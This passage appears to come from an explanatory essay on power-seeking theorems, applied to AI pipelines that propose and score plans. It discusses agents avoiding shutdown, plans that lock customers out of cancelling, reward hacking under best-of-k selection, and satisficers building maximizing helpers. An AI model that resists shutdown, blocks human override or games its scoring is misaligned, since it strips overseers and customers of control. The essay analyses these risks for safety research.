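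- Whenever a criterion makes the procedure favor A, each of the n permutations produces a criterion that makes it favor B.
- The new criteria are all among those under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same criterion, even if they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that, in every orbit, at least n times as many criteria then favor B as favor A.

Suppose that m criteria in an orbit favor A. Each of the n permutations turns them into m different criteria that favor B, and the third condition rules out any overlap between these groups. At least n × m criteria therefore favor B, so at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favors B or is indifferent between the two sets. For Pac-Man, n is 2 and the fraction is 2/3. If survival offered 500 outcomes and death still offered one, the fraction would be 500/501.

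In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that includes both papers, Turner (2022) describes this as a lower bound that rises with the amount of power at stake. In the introduction, Turner also applies the idea to scoring plans and predicts that almost every objective will favor plans that keep the system from being switched off. The theorems support this prediction only if "almost every" has the counting sense above and their other conditions hold.

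### A proposer without goals and an evaluator

Proposition A.11 in Turner and Tadepalli's paper applies the n-to-one result to several ways of choosing among lotteries over outcomes. In a pipeline, each complete plan corresponds to the lottery the evaluator predicts for it. The plan's score is its expected utility, the average of the numbers the criterion assigns to the outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability.

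These ways include taking the plan with the highest score and taking the one with the lowest. *Satisficing* picks at random from all the plans that reach a threshold, as in the table's third rule. *Quantilizing* picks at random from a top fraction of the plans, such as the best 10%. *Boltzmann rationality* gives every plan some chance but makes higher-scoring plans exponentially more likely. With the settings in Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example, an outcome that scores 10 has a 99.3% chance of being chosen over one that scores 5.

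*Best-of-k* is the closest match to a pipeline. The proposer draws k plans uniformly at random from the available set, and the system keeps the one that scores highest. The proposer has no goals and no access to the criterion, and the evaluator only turns predicted outcomes into numbers. But together they meet the theorem's conditions if the available plans have the right structure.

Suppose a company owns an empty site and could use it in 22 ways. It has enough money for two of them, a small warehouse and a parking lot. The other 20 are different kinds of factory, and each requires a large line of credit. A pipeline has one complete plan for each use, and every plan is certain to work. The 20 factory plans all begin by securing the credit.

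If the criterion gives each use a different score, the top-scoring plan begins with the line of credit under 20/22, or about 91%, of the permutations. The theorem gives the same figure, 10/11, because the 20 factories contain ten copies of the two-member set that needs no credit. The criterion scores the finished sites and not the credit, but credit is the first step toward most of those sites.

This doesn't yet make the winning plan power-seeking. A company that really wants a large factory needs the credit, and a plan can secure only as much as the task requires. The theorem counts outcomes that depend on gaining power, without separating necessary resources from excess ones. The danger is clearer if the company wanted the warehouse but a faulty criterion ranks one of the factories above it. Most ways of getting the ranking wrong would then lead to a plan that borrows heavily.

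### When the conditions fail

The symmetry condition requires a relabeling of outcomes that turns the smaller set of lotteries into part of the larger one and leaves the complete set of options unchanged. The site example satisfies this condition because every plan leads to one outcome with certainty. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in an environment can make their version of the condition hard to meet, and they leave near-symmetric cases to future work.

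The original three factory plans don't meet this condition. Suppose the evaluator distinguishes only between a factory that opens on time and one that doesn't. If opening on time scores 1 and failure scores 0, the lock-in plan wins, as before. The only other criterion in the orbit scores failure 1 and success 0. The direct plan wins under that criterion because it is the most likely to fail. Each of these two plans wins under one criterion, so neither has a majority. The counting argument therefore doesn't explain the lock-in plan's success, which depends on the company wanting a factory.

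Turner and Tadepalli's proofs for best-of-k and quantilizing also assume that every available plan is equally likely to be drawn. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the quantilizing result would still hold with unequal probabilities, provided every plan in the larger set were at least as likely as every plan in the smaller one, but real proposers may favor ordinary plans over ambitious ones.

Even the uniform case is more demanding than it sounds, because the draw is over lotteries, not sequences of steps. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random, which soon leads to a crash, from driving to a randomly chosen town, which requires getting onto the road, buying fuel and staying alive. A proposer that strung together random actions would mostly produce plans that fail early, and few would contain a competent attempt to gain power.

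The remaining condition is that the system's choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Theorem A.13 covers any selection rule that meets this condition, provided the symmetry condition also holds. This includes a rule that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to some target, and a rule that flips a coin between satisficing and maximizing. Making the selection rule less ambitious is therefore not enough to avoid the result.

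The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", because the procedure isn't retargetable. In the Pac-Man version, it chooses death whatever the criterion. Permuting the scores doesn't change its choice, so all six criteria in the table lead to death, even though survival has twice as many outcomes.

A pipeline that always selected the cheapest plan, regardless of the evaluator's scores, would be stubborn in this sense. A less extreme example is a rule that discards every plan with a termination fee and then takes the highest remaining score. This rule depends on what a plan contains as well as how good its outcome is, so Theorem A.13 no longer covers the comparison between plans with fees and plans without them. But a procedure that the theorem doesn't cover isn't necessarily safe, since a system that always chose the lock-in plan would be just as stubborn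 as one that always chose the direct plan.

The result also doesn't require a utility function. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. The other five numbers lead to survival, and the theorem applies because changing the number can change the choice.

### First steps and final outcomes

The same theorem can lead to opposite predictions depending on what the criterion scores. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player can jump or move up, down, left or right. Suppose every first move except down leads to death.

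If the criterion scores each possible first move and the system takes the highest-scoring one, four-fifths of the permutations of those scores select a move other than down, and the player dies. If the criterion instead scores where the player ends up much later, most permutations select down, because the player can reach nearly all of the possible endings only by surviving.

A player who starts in the game's first room could be looking at many different screens after 1,000 steps. The great majority of these screens are possible only if the player has left that room. They show other rooms, different point totals and different collections of items. A system that aims for the highest-scoring final screen will therefore leave the room under most permutations of the scores, although where it goes next may vary.

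An evaluator that scores complete plans may compare a hundred projects that have little in common. If most of them require money, staff or permission to operate without interruption, the highest-scoring plan will usually begin by securing those things. Plans for different projects often differ only in their later steps.

People who write criteria don't normally assign an arbitrary number to every possible screen. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet that the player has at the end. This criterion has only four weights to permute. The first room contains a key, and the other three kinds of item are elsewhere. If the weight on keys makes staying best, swapping it with any of the other three weights makes leaving best. At least three times as many permutations therefore favor leaving as favor staying. The argument works for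 this more sensible criterion, but the ratio is much smaller than it would be if every screen had its own score.

A system also has to be capable of reaching the outcomes. An early deep-learning system called DQN scored zero in this game. It never picked up the first key, which the player needs to open a door, so rewarding it for items outside the room could not have taught it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli argue that DQN was not retargetable in this setting, but that later systems that explored much better probably were. They speculate that retargetability will increase with capability, since people can direct a useful system toward many different tasks. Similarly, the evaluator in a pipeline can't select a workable plan for gaining power if the proposer can't write one.

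### Goals that training leaves open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, a fact the counting argument leaves out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how much of the argument still holds after training has ruled out many goals.

A *training-compatible* goal is any reward function that would make the agent's behavior during training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

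Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. The unfamiliar states' rewards played no part in training, so permuting them leaves a goal training-compatible. One action shuts the agent down, and others lead to n states that the agent can keep returning to. If shutdown is the best choice under a compatible goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of those n states. Swapping its reward with that of one of them makes it better to avoid shutdown and keep returning to that state. There are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90% when n is 9, lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

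The result assumes that training gives the agent a goal and that every compatible goal is equally likely. It also assumes a patient agent, a finite world and rewards that are never negative. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, while a terminal state in Turner and colleagues' model gives its reward at every later step, so shutdown starts at a disadvantage.

An evaluator trained on human ratings of plans could be in a partly similar position. The ratings constrain its scores for plans like the rated ones, but leave some freedom in how it scores outcomes that nobody considered. Krakovna and Kramar's argument would apply most directly if training were equally likely to produce any permutation of those remaining scores. That seems doubtful, because a trained model usually extends patterns from familiar cases to new ones. If the raters consistently marked down plans with heavy termination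 fees, the evaluator might also mark down other ways of making a project hard to cancel, including some the raters never saw.

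## Whether results about most criteria apply to evaluators in use

The counting theorems cover all the rearrangements of a criterion's scores, but an evaluator scores each plan with one criterion, which somebody wrote or trained for a purpose. Two philosophers, David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow, doubt that we can learn much about what an AI agent will do from results about most goals. Some of their objections are weaker when applied to evaluators instead of agents, and others are stronger.

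### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Like Gallow, Thorstad separates Bostrom's claim that things like resources are useful for many goals from the prediction that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad also distinguishes a stronger claim, that these agents are likely to pursue such things so far that their success would permanently end humanity's control of its future. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival depends on this third claim.

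Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer would seek great power at serious expense to others, and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

This restraint comes from having other values, and an evaluator has only the values its criterion includes. If the criterion is only the chance that a factory opens on time, it gives the evaluator no reason to mark down a termination fee. Usefulness therefore leads to pursuit more directly in a pipeline than in a person, because the selection rule takes the highest-scoring plan without anything having to want the fee. Costs and risks can still lower that score.

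Going from the lock-in plan to a catastrophic one is a longer step. The lock-in plan already removes the risks of shortage and cancellation, leaving only a 10% chance of technical failure. More power could therefore add at most 0.10 to the score, and only by making technical failure less likely, which taking over the local government wouldn't do. This protection depends on the request, because a criterion like "the largest possible profit over fifty years" has no such limit.

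### Shutdown and Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows, at most, that agents tend to avoid shutdown. The argument needs the further conclusion that a system would try to disempower us. Shutdown avoidance usually comes up later in the argument, as an answer to people who say we could just switch such a system off.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that an agent that likes to keep its options open might take resources and stop people from interfering. But removing people might also reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with, and an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorem already shows agents seeking power. But power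 in the theorem is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek that in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

This objection matters less if the question is only whether a pipeline selects power-seeking plans. A plan can seek power by gaining freedom from interference, so a result about avoiding shutdown would be enough if it carried over from agents to projects. Some power of this kind may be welcome. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a robotic cartographer whose owners might well want it to prevent its own deactivation.

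Thorstad's next objection is more damaging to the counting itself. In the original model, an agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room, or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step but can never leave. Each state might stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the theorem, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards then favor entering Dreamland as favor entering either room.

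A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then the danger seems easy to fix, because designers could give every agent a Dreamland to go to. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about as much as being shut down. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but it means giving up the counting argument. If turning one shutdown state into thousands makes no difference to the agent, then the fact that shutdown was only one state was never much evidence about whether the agent would avoid it.

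The same thing can happen to an evaluator. In the example of the empty site, 20 kinds of factory needed a line of credit and two other uses, a warehouse and a parking lot, did not, so credit came first under 91% of the permutations. Suppose we list the warehouse separately in each of 180 colors. Only 20 of the 201 possible uses then need credit, so the figure drops to about 10%, even though the site and the company's finances haven't changed.

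An evaluator that ignores color would give all 180 warehouses the same score. If we count only criteria that ignore color, the figure goes back to 91%. But if the company cares only whether it gets a factory, a warehouse or a parking lot, the 20 kinds of factory should also count as one, and the figure falls to a third. The figure therefore depends on which differences between outcomes the criterion responds to.

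It is hard to say which differences should count for an agent with unknown goals, but in a pipeline, the requests provide some evidence. Customers may well ask for a bakery rather than a steel mill, but few will ask for a warehouse in a particular one of 180 shades.

### One set of values and its permutations

Thorstad's last objection is that facts about permuted values are little help in predicting how an agent with particular values will behave. His example uses the same small environment, before Dreamland is added. Its eight states are a starting point, shutdown, and three states in each room. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left-hand room at 2, two in the right-hand room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it will shut itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a left-hand state worth 2, the agent goes left, and if we swap it instead with that of a right-hand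 state worth 1, the agent goes right.

These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19%. So most arrangements lead the agent to avoid shutdown, but this agent acts on the values in their original arrangement.

Thorstad rejects the possible reply that the agent was lucky and that slightly different training would have given it one of the other arrangements. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these values the other way round. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, three-quarters of the permutations favor a crime, but that doesn't show that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

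This objection seems right for an evaluator with a fixed criterion. If a company wants a factory and the criterion rewards opening one on time, it doesn't matter that a permuted criterion would reward failing to open it.

The objection also applies to faulty criteria. The theorems don't imply that a faulty criterion is equally likely to be any permutation of the correct one, and actual mistakes suggest that it isn't.

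In one case that Thorstad cites, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick. The system learned to turn the red brick on its end. The reward was wrong in a way closely related to the task. A faulty criterion for the site might similarly favor whichever use had the highest forecast revenue. Whether that led to heavy borrowing would depend on the forecasts, not on how many kinds of factory there are.

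### What random desires do and don't support

Gallow grants much of what Thorstad disputes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires come from a random draw, and asks what she would be likely to choose. Sia gives each "world", a complete way things could turn out, a number for how much she likes it. Before the draw, we expect her to like every world equally. She is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and we can't infer how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others.

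Gallow uses worlds detailed enough to include the choice itself, so Sia might want to calculate digits of pi and prefer not to stop to seize resources, even if doing so would help later. An evaluator is like this if it scores a plan's steps as well as its result. The factory evaluator is not, because it treats an on-time opening as the same outcome however the company achieves it.

Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any one act to another as the reverse. Biases appear only when she has more to choose from or must make several choices in a row, and Gallow finds three of them:

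- **Leaving less to chance.** If the value of every world comes from the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. The value of an unpredictable act is an average over many worlds, so it is rarely extreme enough to come first.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, with ten prizes in all. Nine of the ten possible plans start by waiting, so she will probably wait.
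- **Keeping her desires.** In many simple cases, Sia does better if her later choices reflect what she wants now.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. Having more choices can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same offer each time she survives. If she can play up to ten rounds, ten of her eleven possible plans start with pulling the trigger, so she will probably play if she is equally likely to choose any plan.

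A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, questioned what the result about pairs of acts shows. Any two complete plans may be equally likely to beat each other, while almost all of the plans that could rank first start by improving technology. Similarly, in the site example, a particular factory plan beats the warehouse plan under half of the permutations, but some plan that starts with credit ranks first under 91% of them. An evaluator compares many plans at once, so the 91% figure is the relevant one.

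Gallow replied that two biases compete here. More plans may start with the power-gaining step, but those plans may also be less predictable, and Gallow didn't know which effect would be stronger in the reader's example. For the site example, we can calculate it. Suppose each factory has four equally likely outcomes, the warehouse and the parking lot each have one certain outcome, and all these outcomes get independent values from the same bell curve. The chance that a credit plan wins then falls from 91% to about 67%, so unpredictability weakens the tendency in this case but doesn't reverse it.

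Other readers of the draft rejected the assumption that values are independent, because people usually value similar worlds similarly. Likewise, a criterion that gives a low score to a bakery on the site will probably give a low score to a cookie factory, so 20 kinds of factory don't provide 20 independent chances for a factory to rank first.

Gallow objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial, and compares cost-free power to "cost-free birthday candles". Tarsney, who was also responding to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), points out that his own definitions, unlike Gallow's, don't depend on what a particular agent wants. An agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, but if we know nothing about its values, it is just as likely to enjoy it.

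That last reply depends on a degree of ignorance that the people who run a pipeline don't have. They also don't need a general definition of power, because they can check whether adding spare transformers or a termination fee raises a plan's score on the requests they actually receive.

### A new criterion with every request

Thorstad's objection about permuted values assumes that an agent has one fixed set of values. A general-purpose pipeline gets a new criterion with every request. If one customer wants a bakery on the site and the next wants a warehouse, the evaluator ranks the same plans differently for each. "Most criteria" can then describe the criteria the system is given in use, and not just the criteria it might have had. If 22 customers each ask for a different use of the site, 20 of them will get a plan that starts with a line of credit.

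The case for applying the theorems to pipelines is strongest when the evaluator's criterion changes with each request, because nobody then has to show that the evaluator could easily have had other values. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's point that a general system is useful only if people can direct it toward many different outcomes.

The theorems count every permutation equally, but real requests don't include every permutation. Some permutations describe things nobody wants, such as a factory that fails to open, and others describe things people very rarely want.

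Turner and colleagues also define an action's *optimality probability*, which avoids this problem. It is the chance that the action is optimal when the reward function comes from a given probability distribution. If that distribution is the actual mix of requests, and the system always picks the top-scoring plan, then an action's optimality probability is the share of requests for which the chosen plan starts with that action. The table shows three possible mixes for the site, assuming that each customer's preferred use gets the highest score.

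| Mix of requests | Share of winning plans that start with credit |
| --- | --- |
| All 22 uses are equally common | 91% |
| Each kind of factory is a tenth as common as each small use | 50% |
| 70% warehouse, 20% parking lot, 0.5% for each kind of factory | 10% |

The theorem still holds for the third mix, but only as a statement about its permutations. If we reassign the same 22 percentages at random, the 70% will go to a factory in 20 cases out of 22, and most requests will then need credit. So 10/11 of the permutations favor credit, but the real mix is one of the others. Someone who knows the real mix should predict that 10% of requests will need credit.

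The counting proof can give a weaker guarantee when requests are unequally common. Suppose that each request that leads to a modest plan has n counterparts that lead to a power-gaining plan, that no two requests share a counterpart, and that each counterpart is at least r times as common as the original request. Power-gaining plans then win for at least nr/(1 + nr) of the requests. In the site example, n is 10, so the guarantee is 10/11 if r is 1 and 1/2 if r is 1/10. In the third mix, r is only 1/140 because warehouses are so popular, and the guarantee falls to about 7%.

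The theorems are therefore most useful before anyone knows what the requests will be. A company about to open its pipeline to new customers might reasonably worry that the mix of requests will shift toward larger projects. Once it has a record of those requests, it can count how many are for larger projects.

### The part of the criterion that stays the same

To find out how often a pipeline selects power-seeking plans, we would have to count the requests for which the winning plan gains more power than the task needs. For example, a line of credit isn't excessive if the customer asked for a steel mill. What the requests have in common may affect this count more than how varied they are.

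Suppose every request asks for something different, but the evaluator always scores the chance of success. Termination fees then help both a bakery and a steel mill, because in either case the customer might otherwise cancel. If the evaluator doesn't penalize the fees and they have no other drawbacks, adding them raises the score of any plan that faces some risk of cancellation. This holds for all three mixes in the table and doesn't depend on permuting anything.

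Clark's argument about human override has this form, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is. In a pipeline, that depends on how likely the customer is to cancel the request. Preventing cancellation adds almost nothing to a plan for a report due in ten minutes, because the customer is unlikely to cancel. It could add more to a plan for a ten-year construction project, since the customer may change their mind several times.

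Evaluators may also share a tendency to penalize harmful means. An evaluator trained on human judgments could mark down bribery or coercion whatever the customer wants, and permuting the scores of the final outcomes would not remove that penalty. Thorstad offers some evidence that language models understand such limits. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, and it refused, explaining that this would cause unnecessary harm.

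This is one conversation, and the question named the harm. In a plan for a factory, the termination fee might be one clause in a long supply contract, and the evaluator would have to notice it and recognize how it limits the customer's freedom to cancel. Human raters might not object to the fee either, since such fees can be normal in business. Training on their judgments therefore probably protects less well against an unusually restrictive contract than against mass murder.

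An evaluator that notices the fees must also penalize them enough to reject the plan. In the original example, the fees raised the reserve plan's score by 0.045, so a penalty of 0.05 would be enough. If another customer has a 20% chance of cancelling, the reserve plan scores 0.72, while the lock-in plan scores 0.90 before the penalty and 0.85 after it, so the lock-in plan still wins. With a fixed penalty of 0.05, it wins whenever the chance of cancellation is above about 5.6%. The evaluator would therefore protect only the customers who are least likely to change their minds.

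## How the supply of plans and the strength of selection change the result

A penalty changes how a pipeline scores plans, but the pipeline's choice also depends on which plans the proposer writes and how strongly the selection rule favors high scores. The *base distribution* is how likely the proposer is to write each plan, before any scoring.

### Whether the danger lies in the plans themselves

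Some AI safety researchers think the supply of plans is the main source of danger. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) imagines picking a plan at random, weighted by length, from everything one could write down. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer). Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. Most successful plans would include steps like gathering resources and eliminating potential threats, because these make success likelier.

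If this is right, the danger is "in the task itself" and would remain if people carried out the plan instead of an AI agent. Zack M. Davis made the claim more briefly in a group discussion, arguing that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology.

Bensinger's claim covers only very hard tasks, and a small calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose 1% of the plans a proposer writes are dangerous. If dangerous plans succeed 10% of the time and safe ones 0.01% of the time, then about 91% of the successful plans are dangerous. In the factory example, the lock-in plan succeeds with probability 0.90 and the direct plan with probability 0.7695. If 1% of the proposals were lock-in plans and the rest were direct plans, only about 1.2% of the successful plans would be lock-in plans.

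In a comment on Bensinger's post, Quintin Pope pointed out that human plans don't look like random samples from all the plans that would work, which is some evidence that other search processes won't produce such samples either. A later comment added that one can describe any way of generating plans as random sampling with some set of odds, so anyone making the argument has to specify the odds and how they differ from those of human planners. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that a random plan isn't a particularly good model of a machine learning system, but thinks it is closer to what current methods will produce than a plan from a civilization of brilliant humans would be.

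Turner replies to both Bensinger and Davis in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, from Bensinger's claim about most successful plans, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*. Turner argues that each claim needs an assumption about how an AI system chooses plans. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how the system computes its next action. In a pipeline, that would include the base distribution, the criterion and the selection rule.

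The theorems about retargetable procedures supply the assumption for instrumental convergence. In the other claim, "most plans" has no definite meaning without a probability for each plan. Bensinger's random draw provides those probabilities. It amounts to a simple pipeline in which a proposer writes random text and the system keeps a plan that would work.

Turner accepts that the world determines which plans are available and what one has to give up to get a safe one. The *alignment tax* is the difference in the chance of success between the best plan and the best safe plan. If a safe factory plan is one that leaves the company free to cancel, the tax is 0.045, the difference between the lock-in plan's chance of success and the reserve plan's. Choosing the plan most likely to succeed never incurs this loss, while first discarding every plan with a termination fee always does. Turner thinks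 the danger is really in the task only when no safe plan can succeed at all.

The best response in the comments compares the question to gas in two equal containers joined by an open sliding door. Almost no arrangement of the particles puts more than 55% of them on one side. This is a good first explanation of why a person who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% on one side, even though a device that tracked the particles and moved the door very quickly could do it. Similarly, the fact that most successful plans are dangerous might explain why real attempts go badly, even if a safer way of choosing plans is possible in principle. The commenter took no firm view on whether the comparison holds for AI, but thought that refuting it would take more than pointing out that safer choices are possible.

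The comparison works for gas because the particles' positions have nothing to do with what the person at the door wants. A proposer trained on human writing is different because it has learned from plans that people made, few of which involved killing everyone. But training it to succeed at harder tasks might weaken the influence of those plans. People can investigate this in a pipeline by reading a sample of the proposals.

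Turner allows that a weaker conjecture might be true, namely that optimizing hard for success produces systems that select dangerous plans by default, largely because unsafe plans are so common. This effect depends on both the supply of dangerous plans and the pressure for success, and a pipeline lets researchers change one without the other.

### Drawing more plans from a cautious proposer

Suppose a proposer can write three plans. It writes a low-power plan 90% of the time and each of two high-power plans 5% of the time. The system draws k plans independently and keeps the one with the highest score. We don't know the scoring criterion, so we average over all six ways to rank the three plans.

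In two of the six rankings, the low-power plan comes first. A high-power plan then wins only if every draw is a high-power plan, which has probability 0.1^k.

In two others, the low-power plan comes second, so it wins if it appears at least once and the top-ranked plan never appears. The top-ranked plan never appears with probability 0.95^k, which includes a 0.05^k chance that every draw is the bottom-ranked plan. The low-power plan therefore wins with probability 0.95^k − 0.05^k, and a high-power plan wins with probability 1 − 0.95^k + 0.05^k.

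In the remaining two, the low-power plan comes last and wins only if no other plan appears, so a high-power plan wins with probability 1 − 0.9^k.

| Rank of the low-power plan | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| Last | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| Average | 10% | 35% | 66% |

With 100 draws, all three plans almost always appear, and the proposer's caution has almost no effect on the result. The average approaches 2/3, the figure for three equally likely plans. Drawing the low-power plan 90 times doesn't make it more likely to be selected, because identical plans get identical scores.

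The increase depends on treating the low-power plan as a single plan. If the 90% were divided among 18 different low-power plans, each with a 5% chance and its own score, the proposer would have 20 equally likely plans, two of them high-power. The chance of choosing a high-power plan, averaged over all rankings, would then stay at 10% however many plans the system drew. The 180 warehouse colors raise the same difficulty. The result depends on how many truly different ways the proposer has to score well without gaining power.

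The chance of selecting a high-power plan also depends heavily on the criterion, which the average does not show. If the criterion ranks the low-power plan first, more draws lower that chance, from 10% with one draw to one in ten billion with ten. If it ranks that plan last, ten draws raise the chance to 65%.

When high-power plans are rarer, it takes more draws to produce the same effect. If each had a 0.05% chance instead of 5%, the average would be about 5% at 100 draws. A plan the proposer never writes can't be selected, however many draws there are, so removing a plan from the supply protects against it completely, even if the criterion would have ranked it first.

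Testers can't easily be sure that a proposer never writes a certain kind of plan, though. If 0.3% of a proposer's plans included a termination fee, testers who read 1,000 of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. A system that draws 100 plans for each request would then receive at least one such plan about 26% of the time. A test of the proposer should therefore cover many more plans than the system will draw for a single request.

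### When more selection gives worse results

In the factory example, the criterion is known. Suppose the proposer writes the direct plan 90% of the time, the reserve plan 9% and the lock-in plan 1%. Suppose also that the company values its freedom to cancel at 0.20 on the score's scale, but the criterion omits that value. The lock-in plan then scores 0.90 but is worth 0.70 to the company.

| Plans drawn | Chance of selecting the lock-in plan | Average score | Average value to the company |
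| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 17% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The first few extra draws mostly replace direct plans with reserve plans, which is an improvement. Later draws mostly replace reserve plans with lock-in plans. The score keeps rising, but the value to the company peaks at about 18 draws, and with 100 draws the company is worse off than if it had taken the first plan.

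*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this pattern, in which true quality rises and then falls, is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-k. The paper introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best setting. But finding the peak requires some information about true quality. In the factory example, the company would have to know how much it values being able to cancel, and if it knew that, it could include that value in the criterion.

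Errors in the evaluator can produce the same decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-k is vulnerable when a scoring model is accurate only for a proposer's typical outputs. The paper's remedy is to lower the scores of outputs for which the scoring model is uncertain. This might not help with the lock-in plan, because the evaluator's forecast for that plan may be confident and correct.

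Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most general version of the argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study agents that maximize a fixed objective that scores only outcomes and imperfectly reflects the designer's preferences. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic results unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get even one code change accepted, so it could hardly cause a disaster.

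Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Drawing fewer plans is one way to limit a pipeline. Their agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective, so the catastrophic case is closer to an exhaustive search than to a choice among ten plans.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

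A satisficing rule accepts any plan that reaches a threshold. With the same factory proposer, the system could draw plans one at a time and keep the first that passes. All three plans pass a threshold of 0.75, so the lock-in plan is selected as often as it is proposed, 1% of the time. A threshold of 0.80 excludes the direct plan, and the lock-in plan is then selected 10% of the time. At 0.88, only the lock-in plan passes, so the system draws 100 plans on average before it accepts one.

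Satisficing is therefore gentler when more of the proposer's plans pass. A threshold that sounds modest can be very demanding if the task is hard, and the person who sets it may not know what fraction of plans will reach it.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent that will settle for a good-enough result can often reach it by becoming an agent that pursues the best result, or by building one. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so by that measure it does at least as well as a satisficer in the same position. A self-improving agent may also find it simpler to change itself than to work out a complicated strategy.

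One reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. A player on a game show wants an expected 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin, and if the player loses, the prize is 8. If the player wins, the host offers 9, but a player who refuses them gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse and get 10, so it can expect 9, which meets the target.

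Other readers noted that an agent that picks a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without changing itself. The same is true of a pipeline that scores complete plans. Readers also objected that a satisficer has no reason to prefer the maximizer if an ordinary plan already passes. The satisficer might even avoid ambitious plans, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could fail.

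The possibility that a satisficer will build a maximizer is more relevant to pipelines. As another reader put it, a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to build a helper that maximizes and gathers resources, and the helper may carry on after the original agent is satisfied. One of the factory plans might hand the project to an AI agent told to open the building by any means. If this gives a 0.95 chance of success, it passes every threshold in the example. A satisficing rule treats it the same as any other passing plan, so how often it wins depends on how often the proposer writes it and how many other plans pass.

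### Choosing at random from the best plans

Quantilizing means choosing at random from a fixed top fraction, q, of the plans, instead of setting a score that plans must reach. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a researcher at MIRI, an AI safety institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a version in which the base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

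Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from drawing directly from the base distribution. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a proposer's plans is harmful, and q is 0.1. In the worst case, all the harmful plans are in the top tenth, where they make up one in 100 plans, so the quantilizer picks a harmful plan at most 1% of the time.

More generally, restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q. As long as costs are never negative, the bound follows however badly the criterion is written, and nobody has to know which plans are harmful. But the base distribution has to be safe enough, because if one plan in ten is harmful, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could pick a harmful one every time.

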